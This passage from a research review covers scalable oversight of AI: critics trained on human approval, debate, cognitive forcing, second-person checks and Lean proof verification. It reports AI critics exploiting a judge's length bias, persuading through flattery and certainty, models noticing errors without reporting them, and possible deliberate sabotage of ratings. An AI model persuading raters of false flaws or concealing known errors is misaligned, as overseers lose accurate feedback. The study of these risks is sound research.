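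### Would a critic trained on approval learn to persuade?

Developers often train a critic to write critiques that raters approve of. Raters can approve a critique because it is true or because it sounds true, and the reward is the same either way. A critic that can't find a real flaw can still earn a higher reward by making a doubtful objection more convincing. The same incentive can lead a policy trained on ratings to produce answers that look right.

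A critic's incentive to be right is stronger when raters are better at telling true critiques from false ones. A critic gains a lot by being right if raters approve 90% of true critiques and 30% of false ones, but nothing if they approve 80% of both.

Jones and colleagues found that on some questions, but not on others, an assistant was more persuasive when it argued for the truth. On the first question of their first two experiments, which participants had answered with high confidence, the assistant won people over 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On the questions people were least sure about, the first experiment found no significant difference (76% for the truth and 82% for a falsehood). Approval may therefore be least reliable as a reward on the questions where people most need a critic's help.

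Models also use persuasive techniques that training could reinforce. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words of complete certainty, such as "totally", than human persuaders, and that this statistically accounted for part of its persuasive advantage. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most associated with success. Both findings are correlations, and neither study trained a model on people's approval.

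Some evidence comes from training, though the judge was a model, not a human. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic that learned to persuade the judge by exploiting its bias towards length, yet the policy trained with that critic became more accurate.

Recchia and colleagues cite earlier work in which advisers argued for an assigned answer. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. The advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time, which a critic trained with reliable feedback would not normally do. Recchia and colleagues also describe a proposal to let a model choose which answer to defend and reward it according to how strongly it convinces an evaluator, but they did not train a model this way.

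The best evidence against the concern is CriticGPT, which became better at finding naturally occurring bugs after training on contractors' ratings. But most of those ratings came from contractors who had inserted a bug in the code themselves. The result therefore supports training critics on raters' approval when the raters know about a real flaw. It is weaker evidence about critics trained with raters who must rely on their own impressions.

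No published study appears to have measured how often human raters believe a critic's false comments before and after the critic is trained on human approval. McAleese and colleagues measured how often CriticGPT invented problems, but not whether those invented problems were more convincing than ChatGPT's. If they were, a critic could make fewer false claims after training and still mislead raters more often.

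## Which arrangements stop raters from simply following the aid?

No arrangement tested fully stops people from following a wrong aid. In one experiment, delaying the advice or asking people for their own verdict first reduced the problem but left much of it. Having two models argue opposite sides helps most when judges cannot read the source material themselves. Warnings alone are not enough. The evidence for having a second person check is promising but indirect.

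### Asking for a verdict first

A rater who reads a critique before the answer may never form their own opinion. But if they have already marked a function correct when they read that it fails on empty input, the disagreement gives them a reason to run it.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea and two similar ones. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the photographs. Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The researchers call these three arrangements cognitive forcing because they push people to think before accepting advice.

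| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all photographs | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Same, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Same, when the AI was right (implied by the rows above) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those with no AI. The implied figures also suggest that the steps slightly lowered accuracy when the AI was right, which is why overall accuracy hardly changed. By the break-even rule for aids, this AI had to be right about 56% of the time to be worth showing immediately, and about 45% to be worth showing after a forcing step.

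The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so a short pause may work as well as recording a verdict. People found the system more complex with a forcing step, and the designs that best kept them from simply following the AI tended to be the ones they liked and trusted least. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy demanding thinking improved significantly when the AI was wrong.

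Having raters record a verdict before they see advice gives little protection against a persuasive adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 and then questioned a GPT-4o adviser, which argued for the right answer about half the time. The published breakdown implies that accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. Everyone gave a verdict first, so the study doesn't measure how much worse they would have done without that step. The dermatology experiment that Liu reanalysed also collected answers before showing advice, and wrong advice still lowered accuracy by about seven points.

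Raters may also do the opposite and defend their first verdict. In a study by Dong and colleagues, experts scored teaching videos before seeing an AI judge's scores, and they seldom revised their own. Where the researchers had not altered the AI's scores, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's comments. The improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points against reference scores made without AI. Some of the improvement may also come from taking a second look, because no group rescored the videos unaided.

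If raters must record a verdict before seeing the critique, they also have to review each answer in full without help. For code that takes fifty minutes to read, this removes any time the critic might have saved. But the developer gets an unaided verdict on every answer, and can use it to see how often the critic changes a rater's mind and, where there is a gold label, whether the change was right.

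### Two models on opposite sides

In a debate, two models defend different answers and a person chooses between them. Each model can strengthen its case by exposing the other's errors, so the judge does not have to find them alone. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who is assigned to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, which had the full story, debated for three rounds. They could quote the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used a similar design, but most of the debaters were students from a university debating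 team.

The main negative results come from experiments that limited how long judges could read the text. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges one argument for each answer. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments by professional writers. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgement.

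In the most recent human study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, with about 100 people in each of five conditions. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed.

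| Study | What judges could read | Without or before arguments | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Arguments and quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Arguments and quotations | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Arguments and quotations | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | The story, quotations and arguments | 74.8% | – | 72.2% |
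| Rahman and colleagues | The claim and arguments citing sources | 61–63% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two statements and arguments | 41–51% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

The small fall in Parrish and colleagues' experiment was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between GPT-4's debates and its single-adviser sessions. Debate significantly improved accuracy in both newer studies, although the accuracy of Carro and colleagues' judges still ended only a little above chance.

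Much of the gain in the hidden-story experiments comes from giving judges information about the story. A judge who has not read it can do little better than guess, and every genuine quotation reveals part of it. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average, but those passages were well chosen. An ordinary rater can already read the answer, run the code or search the web, so arguments add less. Jain and colleagues' raters could do their own research, and seeing two opposing fact-checks neither helped nor hurt them. A rater with twenty minutes to judge a change to a huge software project is more like the judge who cannot see the story, so debate might help more there.

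Comparing debate with a single adviser also makes debate look better than it would against a good critic, because the adviser is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this worst case to imitate a model that has learned to deceive its raters. If people had responded to right and wrong advice as they did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, an adviser who was right more than about 70% of the time would have matched or beaten debate. The same calculation gives roughly 85% for Michael and colleagues' study, where human advisers deceived judges in 40% of the sessions in which they argued for the wrong answer. Debate is therefore most valuable when developers do not know how reliable their critic is, or suspect that it fails on the answers that matter.

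Advisers' skill affects debates differently from arrangements with a single adviser. In 2023, GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. When it was the only adviser, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% if it argued for the right one. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by sampling up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. With a model as judge, greater persuasiveness made verdicts less accurate when there was a single adviser but more accurate in debates. If the same is true of human raters, a critic trained on raters' approval would be safer with an opponent than alone.

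Debate still depends on the honest side making a good case. Khan and colleagues found that in 67% of the debates human judges got wrong, the model arguing for the right answer had chosen poor quotations. When judges went wrong with a single adviser, the most common cause, in 74% of cases, was failing to get the key evidence out of an adviser that was hiding it. Of the judges surveyed, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. If judges had no way to verify quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

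Showing raters both sides need not take much extra time. Michael and colleagues' debates were about a third shorter than their single-adviser sessions, and Khan and colleagues' judges were just as accurate with a finished transcript as when they could ask questions. But raters must still read two cases instead of one. In Si and colleagues' fact-checking study, people also did worse with two-sided explanations than with ordinary ones when the ordinary explanation was right.

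### Warnings, training and feedback

Warnings are easy to add, but Jain and colleagues' raters over-relied on the AI's reasoning and verdicts despite repeated warnings. Dong and colleagues also warned their experts, who caught 29% of the planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Neither study had a group without warnings, so the warnings may still have helped somewhat.

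Training is more promising, although these studies did not isolate its effect. Khan and colleagues put 30 people through a training phase and kept the 21 who agreed most with other judges and gave the best explanations. Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after every session, but the judges' accuracy still varied widely. The best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged.

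Requiring judges to hear more before deciding could prevent some mistakes. In a third of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, before anyone could answer the argument that had persuaded them. The researchers suggest requiring one more round in both situations. For a rater using a critic, the equivalent would be requiring a test or a second look at the source before a changed verdict counts.

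Feedback on practice cases can also make people rely too much on an aid. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback helped students resist an assistant that had always been wrong, but made them more likely to accept a wrong answer from one that had always been right. They learned how reliable the assistant usually was, which did not help them recognise an exception. Training for raters should therefore include cases in which a generally good critic is wrong, especially on the kinds of answers where it tends to fail.

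### Having a second person check

A second rater can catch a false critique that fooled the first. Suppose a false critique convinces each rater 40% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of a false acceptance falls to 16% when both must accept it. If the critique is persuasive for reasons that affect everyone, the chance stays close to 40%. Requiring agreement also rejects some true critiques. If each rater independently accepts 80% of those, both will accept only 64%.

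Combining independent judgements seems to work better than discussion. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of several people who had read a debate, accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 43.1% for the votes the same people cast before reading it. In another condition, groups of two to four people discussed the question for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, and accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Khan and colleagues pooled up to six judgements per question and gave more weight to confident ones, which raised accuracy with debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

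These experiments pooled verdicts and did not have a second person review critiques that the first had accepted. The closest evidence comes from Cen and colleagues' study of video captions, where a model trained on human critiques did better when a second person had checked the critiques. But people wrote those critiques, and they may make different mistakes from a model.

Checking everything twice roughly doubles the work, but a developer who records each rater's verdict before and after they see the aid could send only the changed verdicts to a second person. In Rahman and colleagues' 448 single-adviser sessions, the breakdown implies that people changed their answer 164 times, 85 times from right to wrong and 79 times the other way. Reviewing those sessions, 37% of the total, would have covered every right answer that people abandoned. The second person should not see the critic's verdict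 or the first rater's decision before judging, since either could sway them. This check would not catch errors that both the rater and the critic had missed.

### When does a person with an aid beat both?

A rater with an aid can do better than the rater alone and still do worse than the aid alone. According to Jain and colleagues, a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams of people and AI frequently perform worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams were more likely to beat both when the person was better than the AI at the task, or when the AI did only part of it.

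A simple calculation shows why the person's relative strength matters. Suppose a rater sees an AI's verdict on whether an answer is correct and either accepts or reverses it. The rater improves on the AI only if

*share of AI verdicts that are wrong × share of those the rater reverses > share that are right × share of those the rater reverses*

The experts in Dong and colleagues' study rejected 44% of the planted wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones. The table applies those rates to AIs of different accuracy.

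| AI alone | AI with a rater who reverses 44% of wrong verdicts and 10% of right ones |
|---|---|
| 60% | 71.6% |
| 80% | 80.8% |
| 90% | 85.4% |
| 95% | 87.7% |

The same rater considerably improves a weak AI's verdicts but makes a strong AI's verdicts worse, because a strong AI leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct verdicts to overturn. To improve on an AI that is right 95% of the time, a rater would have to overturn its wrong verdicts at more than 19 times the rate of its right ones. A rater who knows the subject better than the AI is more likely to manage this.

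This is a problem for current oversight, because raters are now often weaker than the AI that assists them. As early as 2024, adding contractors to CriticGPT did not make its reviews more comprehensive. Developers can still benefit from raters by giving them the cases that people judge better than the AI. Jain and colleagues, for example, sent people only the sentences their checker was unsure about. Developers can also limit the AI to a subtask, such as finding quotations, and leave the verdict to the rater.

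Jain and colleagues argue that AI raters may have particular weaknesses that a policy could learn to exploit, and that future models might deliberately sabotage ratings. They add that people remain the authority on what people want. These arguments support keeping some human verdicts independent of the aid, even where the aid is more accurate on average.

### How the arrangements compare

The experiments below used different tasks, so the figures are comparable within a row but not between rows. Arrows go from accuracy without the arrangement to accuracy with it, unless otherwise noted in the row.

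| Arrangement | When the aid is right | When the aid is wrong | Added rater time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing step before advice, compared with advice at once (Buçinca and colleagues) | about 72% → 67% | 8% → 27% | 30 seconds for the delay; a full review if the verdict comes first |
| Single adviser after a first verdict, compared with that verdict (Rahman and colleagues) | 62% → 84% | 61% → 37% | About 11 minutes per claim in total |
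| Debate after a first verdict (Rahman and colleagues) | 63% → 70% overall; one side is always right | Same figure; one side is always wrong | About 11 minutes per claim in total |
| Two opposing fact-checks (Jain and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change | Slower; the longest aid to read |
| Evidence without a verdict (Jain and colleagues) | 71% → 79% | 62% → 64%, not significant | Slower; no clear benefit once raters had practice |
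| Warnings | No comparison without them | No comparison without them | Almost none |
| Feedback on earlier cases (Jones and colleagues) | Not measured separately | Followed wrong advice: 48% → 21% after a bad record, 38% → 67% after a good one | Not measured |
| Combined votes after a debate, compared with votes before it (Carro and colleagues) | 43% → 63% overall | Not measured separately | One full judgement per extra person |
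| Second person checks accepted critiques | Not measured in these studies | Not measured in these studies | Up to double |

None of these experiments gave raters a critic's list of comments on an answer, which may be easier to resist than an adviser who replies to them. Until someone tests this, the safest way to use a critic of unknown reliability is probably to show raters evidence without a verdict and to collect some ratings from people who never see the critic's output. Asking raters for their own verdict before they see the critic's output is worth the extra effort mainly on a sample of answers, where it shows how often the critic leads them to a wrong verdict.

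## Do the gains on code carry over to prose, mathematics and open-ended answers?

The gains carry over only in part. Critique models also find serious problems in prose, mathematics and research papers, and raters with critiques have reported more flaws in several kinds of text. But outside code, raters often have no quick way to confirm a reported flaw, and the experiments with human raters are fewer and weaker. A mathematical proof can be easier to check than code if it is written in a formal language. Questions of taste or values have no right answer to compare ratings with, so nobody can measure whether critiques make those ratings more accurate.

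### Why code is a favourable case

Comments on code are often easy to confirm because, as in Leike's example, they can name a faulty line and an input that makes the program fail. Comments on other kinds of answers often lack a specific location for the error, a test that demonstrates it, or both.

The difficulty of confirming a flaw can vary as much within one answer as between subjects. Suppose an answer advises a tenant on recovering a deposit. If the critique is that the answer gives the wrong deadline, the rater can look up the deadline in a few minutes. If it is that the answer leaves out the small-claims court, the rater has to decide whether a good answer needed to mention it. If it is that the suggested letter sounds too hostile, the rater can only compare that opinion with their own.

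### Answers that a first rater had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless. Most of the answers were not code, unlike those CriticGPT had learned to criticise. The team generated one critique per answer, without the search procedure. When a critique reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

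These figures do not show that critiques made raters four times as likely to catch a serious flaw, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% appears to cover "flawless" answers in general. A good critic flags answers that are more likely to be bad, so raters would mark down more of them even without critiques.

For example, suppose 15 of every 100 "flawless" answers have a serious flaw, and an unaided rater catches 40% of these flaws, marking down 6 of the 100 answers. Now suppose the critic flags 40 answers, including 12 of the 15 flawed ones. An unaided rater who saw only those 40 would mark down about 12% of them, twice the original rate. A rater who caught 80% of the flaws with the critique's help would mark down 24%, doubling the rate again.

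The contractors' tasks also differed, since one group judged a specific criticism and the other rated an answer afresh. There was no gold label, so some contractors may have accepted false criticisms. A fairer test would use only flagged answers and show the critique to a random half of the raters.

The result is better evidence that a critic can choose which answers deserve a second look. The contractors judged that about a quarter of the flagged answers had a serious problem. McAleese and colleagues raised that share and reduced invented problems by starting with the answers whose critiques their reward model scored highest. But about three quarters of the flags did not lead to a large change in rating, and a person still had to spend time reviewing each one.

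### Short answers about climate change

*Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) tested critiques on prose in 2023. Several models answered 300 questions about climate change in three or four sentences each. Three raters with a relevant education judged each answer on eight qualities, including clarity, tone, accuracy and completeness. GPT-4 wrote a critique for each quality. For the qualities concerned with content, it received Wikipedia passages and had to quote them verbatim to support any objection.

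The answers had no gold labels, so the researchers wrote 30 examples that each contained a particular problem. The majority of three raters detected 77% of the problems with critiques (23 of 30) and 60% without (18 of 30). Even if critiques never caused a group to miss a problem, so that the results differed on only five examples, all five differences would fall in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time. Every example contained a problem, so the test could not measure false alarms on sound answers.

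Bulian and colleagues also compared three groups of raters on ordinary GPT-4 answers. Raters who had never seen critiques reported the fewest problems, and those who were shown critiques reported the most. Raters who had seen critiques in earlier studies, but had none this time, fell in between. The researchers suggest that people learn from repeated exposure. These raters may have learned to notice real problems, or to look for whatever GPT-4 tends to criticize. The researchers warn that a model may wrongly convince raters that a problem exists.

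Quotations make some of these objections easy to check, much as search results do for factual claims. They help less with omissions, because an answer can have a source for everything in it and still leave out what the reader most needs. In a further analysis, the extent to which Wikipedia supported an answer's key points had almost no correlation with raters' scores for accuracy (0.03) or completeness (−0.02).

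### Checking mathematical solutions

A critic can point to an exact step in a mathematical argument, but the rater may need expertise to confirm the objection. If the objection is that step 7 divides by *x* − *y*, the rater only has to check whether *x* can equal *y*. If the objection is that step 7 does not follow from step 6, the rater may have to look for a proof that it does, which could take hours.

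No published randomised trial appears to have tested whether critiques help people check proofs. The closest evidence comes from *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen judges, all former contestants at or near the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, graded 5,062 AI-written proofs. After several hundred proofs, the researchers began showing the judges a summary of possible problems written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which was instructed not to give a verdict. The judges reported that the summaries made them considerably faster and better at detecting errors.

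The researchers checked for bias by comparing the judges' verdicts with o4-mini's own. They agreed about equally often before and after the summaries appeared, which is some evidence that judges did not simply follow the model. But agreement would probably have risen if the summaries had revealed many errors that judges would otherwise have missed, so the summaries may have saved time without changing many verdicts. The judges were also gaining experience, and the mix of problems changed over the project.

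Even these experts missed errors that an aid might have caught. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, and most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. If each judge errs independently with probability *p*, then (1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904, so *p* is about 5%. The true rate could be higher, because two judges who overlook the same error still agree.

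Raters also have to decide how much a confirmed error matters. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had teaching assistants and OpenAI's o3-mini grade 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. Graduate assistants' grades for solution quality matched those of undergraduate assistants 86.7% of the time, but matched the model's only 67.3% of the time. The model often found a real mistake but penalised it more harshly than the assistants did. It also marked students down for omitting steps that the course allowed them to skip.

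Thirteen other assistants ranked the written feedback without knowing its source. They often found the model's comments useful when a solution had major errors, but too long when it was largely correct. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that models point out possible problems and people assign the grade. The study covers one course and an older model, but better mathematical ability would not remove the difficulty, because whether a skipped step counts as an error depends on what the teacher expects.

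### Tests with known flaws in several subjects

A critic can help a rater only if it names the right flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets for testing whether critics do this. The datasets contain long solutions or arguments, and experts judged which are sound and what is wrong with the others.

- **Mathematics and related subjects:** 95 problems, each with a correct solution and a version in which GPT-4 had inserted an error. The researchers checked and revised these errors.
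- **Science:** 191 graduate-level questions. Experts tried to make the flawed solutions subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access.
- **Medicine:** GPT-4's own answers to 319 exam questions, most of which it got wrong. Two clinicians reviewed each answer.
- **Programming:** 648 contest problems, each with a proposed solution and AI-written arguments for and against it.
- **Law, surgery and Lojban:** 452 AI-written arguments that experts annotated sentence by sentence. Lojban is an invented language with a strict grammar.

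Gold labels were harder to get outside code when the datasets were built. In about 5% of the programming problems, the annotators disagreed with each other or with the expected label, and a computer scientist resolved the disagreement. In medicine, neither clinician chose the official answer to 97 of the 319 questions (30%), although they reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each. In law, surgery and Lojban, between 16% and 23% of the sentences drew an objection from only one reviewer. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ and the medical questions were unusually hard. Still, a rater who doubts a critic's comment on a medical answer may not get a clear answer even from a specialist.

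The 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws* tested models including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. The table shows how often the best model for each task described the same flaw as the experts, with a human comparison where one exists.

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and related subjects | 87% | – |
| Science | 69% | – |
| Medicine | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Law | 82% | 59% (one lawyer) |
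| Surgery | 82% | 85% (majority of three clinicians) |
| Lojban | 87% | 87% (one expert) |
| Arguments that reach the wrong verdict on a program | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for a wrong reason | 40% | 26% |

Another model judged whether two descriptions matched, which may have favoured certain styles. Even so, models can clearly find flaws in more than code. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so current critics probably do better.

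No raters used the models' critiques in these tests, but the last row suggests how they might respond to a bad critique. When an argument reached the right verdict on a program for a wrong reason, experts identified the flaw only about a quarter of the time. Some of the misses may be due to ambiguity, because experts often disagreed about how to describe the flaw. A rater who accepts such a critique will still score the program correctly, but training a critic on raters' approval will then reward it for a false explanation.

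### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. A small program called the kernel verifies that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. A rater with a Lean proof still has to check that the theorem in the file matches the question, but does not have to read the proof or trust a critic's opinion of it.

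The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is that the zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero) all have real part ½, apart from a known series at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Suppose someone accidentally wrote a formal statement that covered only zeros with real part greater than 1. No such zeros exist, so the statement would be true and easy to prove. Lean would accept the proof, but the hypothesis itself would still be unproved.

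On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, a joint statement on the Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. The formal statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had already examined it, and two separate tools confirmed that the release proved exactly that statement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, so the code did not assume its own conclusion as an extra axiom.

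The release also contains theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function, and the statements of these theorems did not come from Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these statements clause by clause. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes zeros that would otherwise make the statement false. A person still has to understand such details, but needs to read only about twenty lines instead of 17 million.

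People can disagree about whether a formal statement matches the informal one it is meant to express. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow with an added force, along with about 230,000 lines of Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that critics disputed whether the formal statement captured the informal one. A Lean proof also does not show that the English text beside it is correct. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that the formal proofs of ten other OpenAI results establish the statements in the code, but that people have not necessarily reconstructed every informal argument independently.

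Most mathematical answers that raters see come without a Lean proof, and a failed attempt to write one does not show that an answer is wrong. For proofs in ordinary language, raters still depend on critics. Liu describes OSVerify, a system in which one AI agent proposes errors and another tries to validate them. In each of 11 OpenAI preprints, it found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked. Liu presents OSVerify as one of the team's own systems, so the evaluation is not independent.

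### Reviews of research papers

Assessing a research paper involves both checking claims, such as a calculation, and making judgements, such as whether the result is important. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. Each of the 22,977 papers under full review received one clearly labelled AI review as well as human reviews. The AI system could run code and search the web. Its reviews listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score.

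In 5,834 survey responses, authors and members of the reviewing committee rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated AI reviews better on six of nine qualities, with the largest lead (0.67 points) for identifying technical errors. On the other three, respondents thought AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), to contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and to make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). In written comments, people most often complained that the AI reviews judged novelty and importance poorly, but they also mentioned misread material and excessive length.

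These are opinions from volunteers, and authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Authors favored AI reviews by larger margins than committee members did, so authors' feelings about their human reviewers may explain some of the difference.

The researchers also planted 783 errors in published papers and used a model to judge whether the system's reviews identified them.

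| Kind of planted error | Errors identified |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 76% |
| Evaluation methods | 75% |
| The paper's story | 67% |
| Presentation | 57% |
| Significance | 45% |

The system did best on the more technical errors and worst on errors about a paper's significance, which fits the written complaints. Its significance stage caught 53% of the significance errors, but the system left some of these out of its final review, so part of the problem was choosing what to include.

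Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch. But 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. Many of the new concerns may have been too minor to affect their view, or they may have disregarded some important ones. We can't tell from the survey, because nobody knows which papers deserved a different verdict.

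### Taste and values

Developers also ask raters which joke is funnier, which poem is more moving or which reply treats a moral disagreement more fairly. They want to learn what people prefer, so the rater's own reaction is the information they need. Experts cannot supply a gold label, because their preference is only another opinion. Researchers can measure how often raters agree, but critiques can increase agreement without improving the ratings.

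Suppose two raters with no shared taste choose between two poems, so they agree half the time. Both then read a critique that favours one poem. If each adopts the critic's choice 80% of the time and otherwise chooses as before, each picks the critic's favourite 90% of the time, and the two agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). All the added agreement comes from the critic, so a reward model trained on these ratings would learn the critic's taste as if it were the public's.

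A critique can also change someone's preference for a good reason. It might reveal that a poem copies another writer's lines, or that a proposed compromise would hurt people the rater had forgotten. Researchers cannot distinguish such cases from conformity using agreement figures alone, but they could learn more by randomly varying which poem the critique attacks. If raters tend to turn against whichever poem is attacked, the critic is determining their preferences. Developers could also limit critiques to points raters can check, such as whether a requested sonnet has fourteen lines, and ask people who have not seen a critique which poem they prefer.

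## How capable must the critic be compared with the model it checks?

A critic can be less capable than the model it checks and still be useful, but nobody has established how large the difference can be. A model's mistakes get harder to detect as it improves, and a critic that tends to make the same mistakes will often miss them, however capable it is.

A developer can use a critic that is weaker than the model it checks, a copy of that model, or a stronger model. A weaker critic takes less compute to run, but it may not be able to follow the answer. A copy can follow the answer about as well as the original model could when writing it, but has the same gaps in its knowledge. A stronger critic may be able to identify what the model got wrong, but a developer training its most capable model has nothing stronger to use.

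### A model can know an answer is poor and not say why

Saunders and colleagues compared how well the same model generates answers, judges whether an answer has flaws, and critiques an answer by describing a flaw. They measured each ability by the quality of the answers it produces.

| Ability | How the researchers measured it | Right answers in an invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | The model writes one answer | 50% |
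| Judging | The model writes two answers and keeps the one it thinks less likely to be flawed | 65% |
| Critiquing | The model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person assesses the critiques, and the answer with the less serious valid flaw wins | 58% |

In the invented example, the gap between generating and judging is 15 points, so the model can recognise some of its own bad answers. The gap between generating and critiquing is 8 points, which is how much a person gains by choosing with the help of the model's critiques. The remaining 7 points are the gap between critiquing and judging, and represent answers that the model rates as poor without giving a reason that a person can confirm.

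Suppose a model summarises a story and gives the wrong town as its setting. The model then gives its summary a low score, but its critique mentions only that a minor character is missing. A rater who reads the critique will think the omission trivial and may approve the summary.

Some of this gap may arise because a model can mark a summary down without having found a flaw in it. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model could instead be recognising the writing style of a contractor whose summaries often contain mistakes.

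The gap can also be negative, meaning that a model critiques better than it judges, because a critic can raise an objection it is unsure of and let a person reject it if it is wrong. This happened with reading-comprehension questions and with addition problems, where a critique had to name a wrong digit. For example, if the model says that 505,579 + 900,050 is 1,505,629, the critique is that the hundred-thousands digit should be 4. On summaries and logic puzzles, models judged better than they critiqued. As models grew, the gap stayed about the same on summaries and showed no consistent trend on the other tasks.

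Newer models also detect errors without reporting them. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that the models often still reached the right final answer without mentioning the error. A rater reading that reasoning would not learn that anything had gone wrong.

### Model size and critique training

In the 2022 study, larger models' answers were harder to fault. Contractors found nothing to criticise in over 30% of summaries from the best of the five models, compared with less than 15% from the worst. Larger models still wrote helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries more often than smaller models did, so as models grew, their ability to criticise improved faster than their flaws became harder to find.

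Saunders and colleagues did not assume that this pattern would continue. It was less clear on the artificial tasks, and they had not used reinforcement learning on either the answers or the critiques. A model that learns from raters' approval might become better at hiding flaws than at finding them.

McAleese and colleagues compared the effect of training CriticGPT on critiques with the effect of using a larger model. They trained models with between about one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pre-training compute and the full amount. (Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and usually uses the most compute.) Larger models missed fewer of the bugs that contractors had inserted, and training on critiques also reduced misses substantially. Extending this trend, the team estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT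 running without its search procedure.

The team called this extrapolation naive because it goes well beyond the largest model they tested. It also applies only to inserted bugs, where CriticGPT did best. But human contractors judged whether each critique caught the bug. The result suggests that a developer can get a much better critic from the model it has, without needing a stronger one.

### Do current models find flaws in their own work?

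Models judge their own work more leniently when it appears earlier in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In one experiment, models wrote fixes for software problems and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each fix was to be correct. They gave the rating in the same reply as the fix, in a later reply, or in a new conversation where the user supplied the code.

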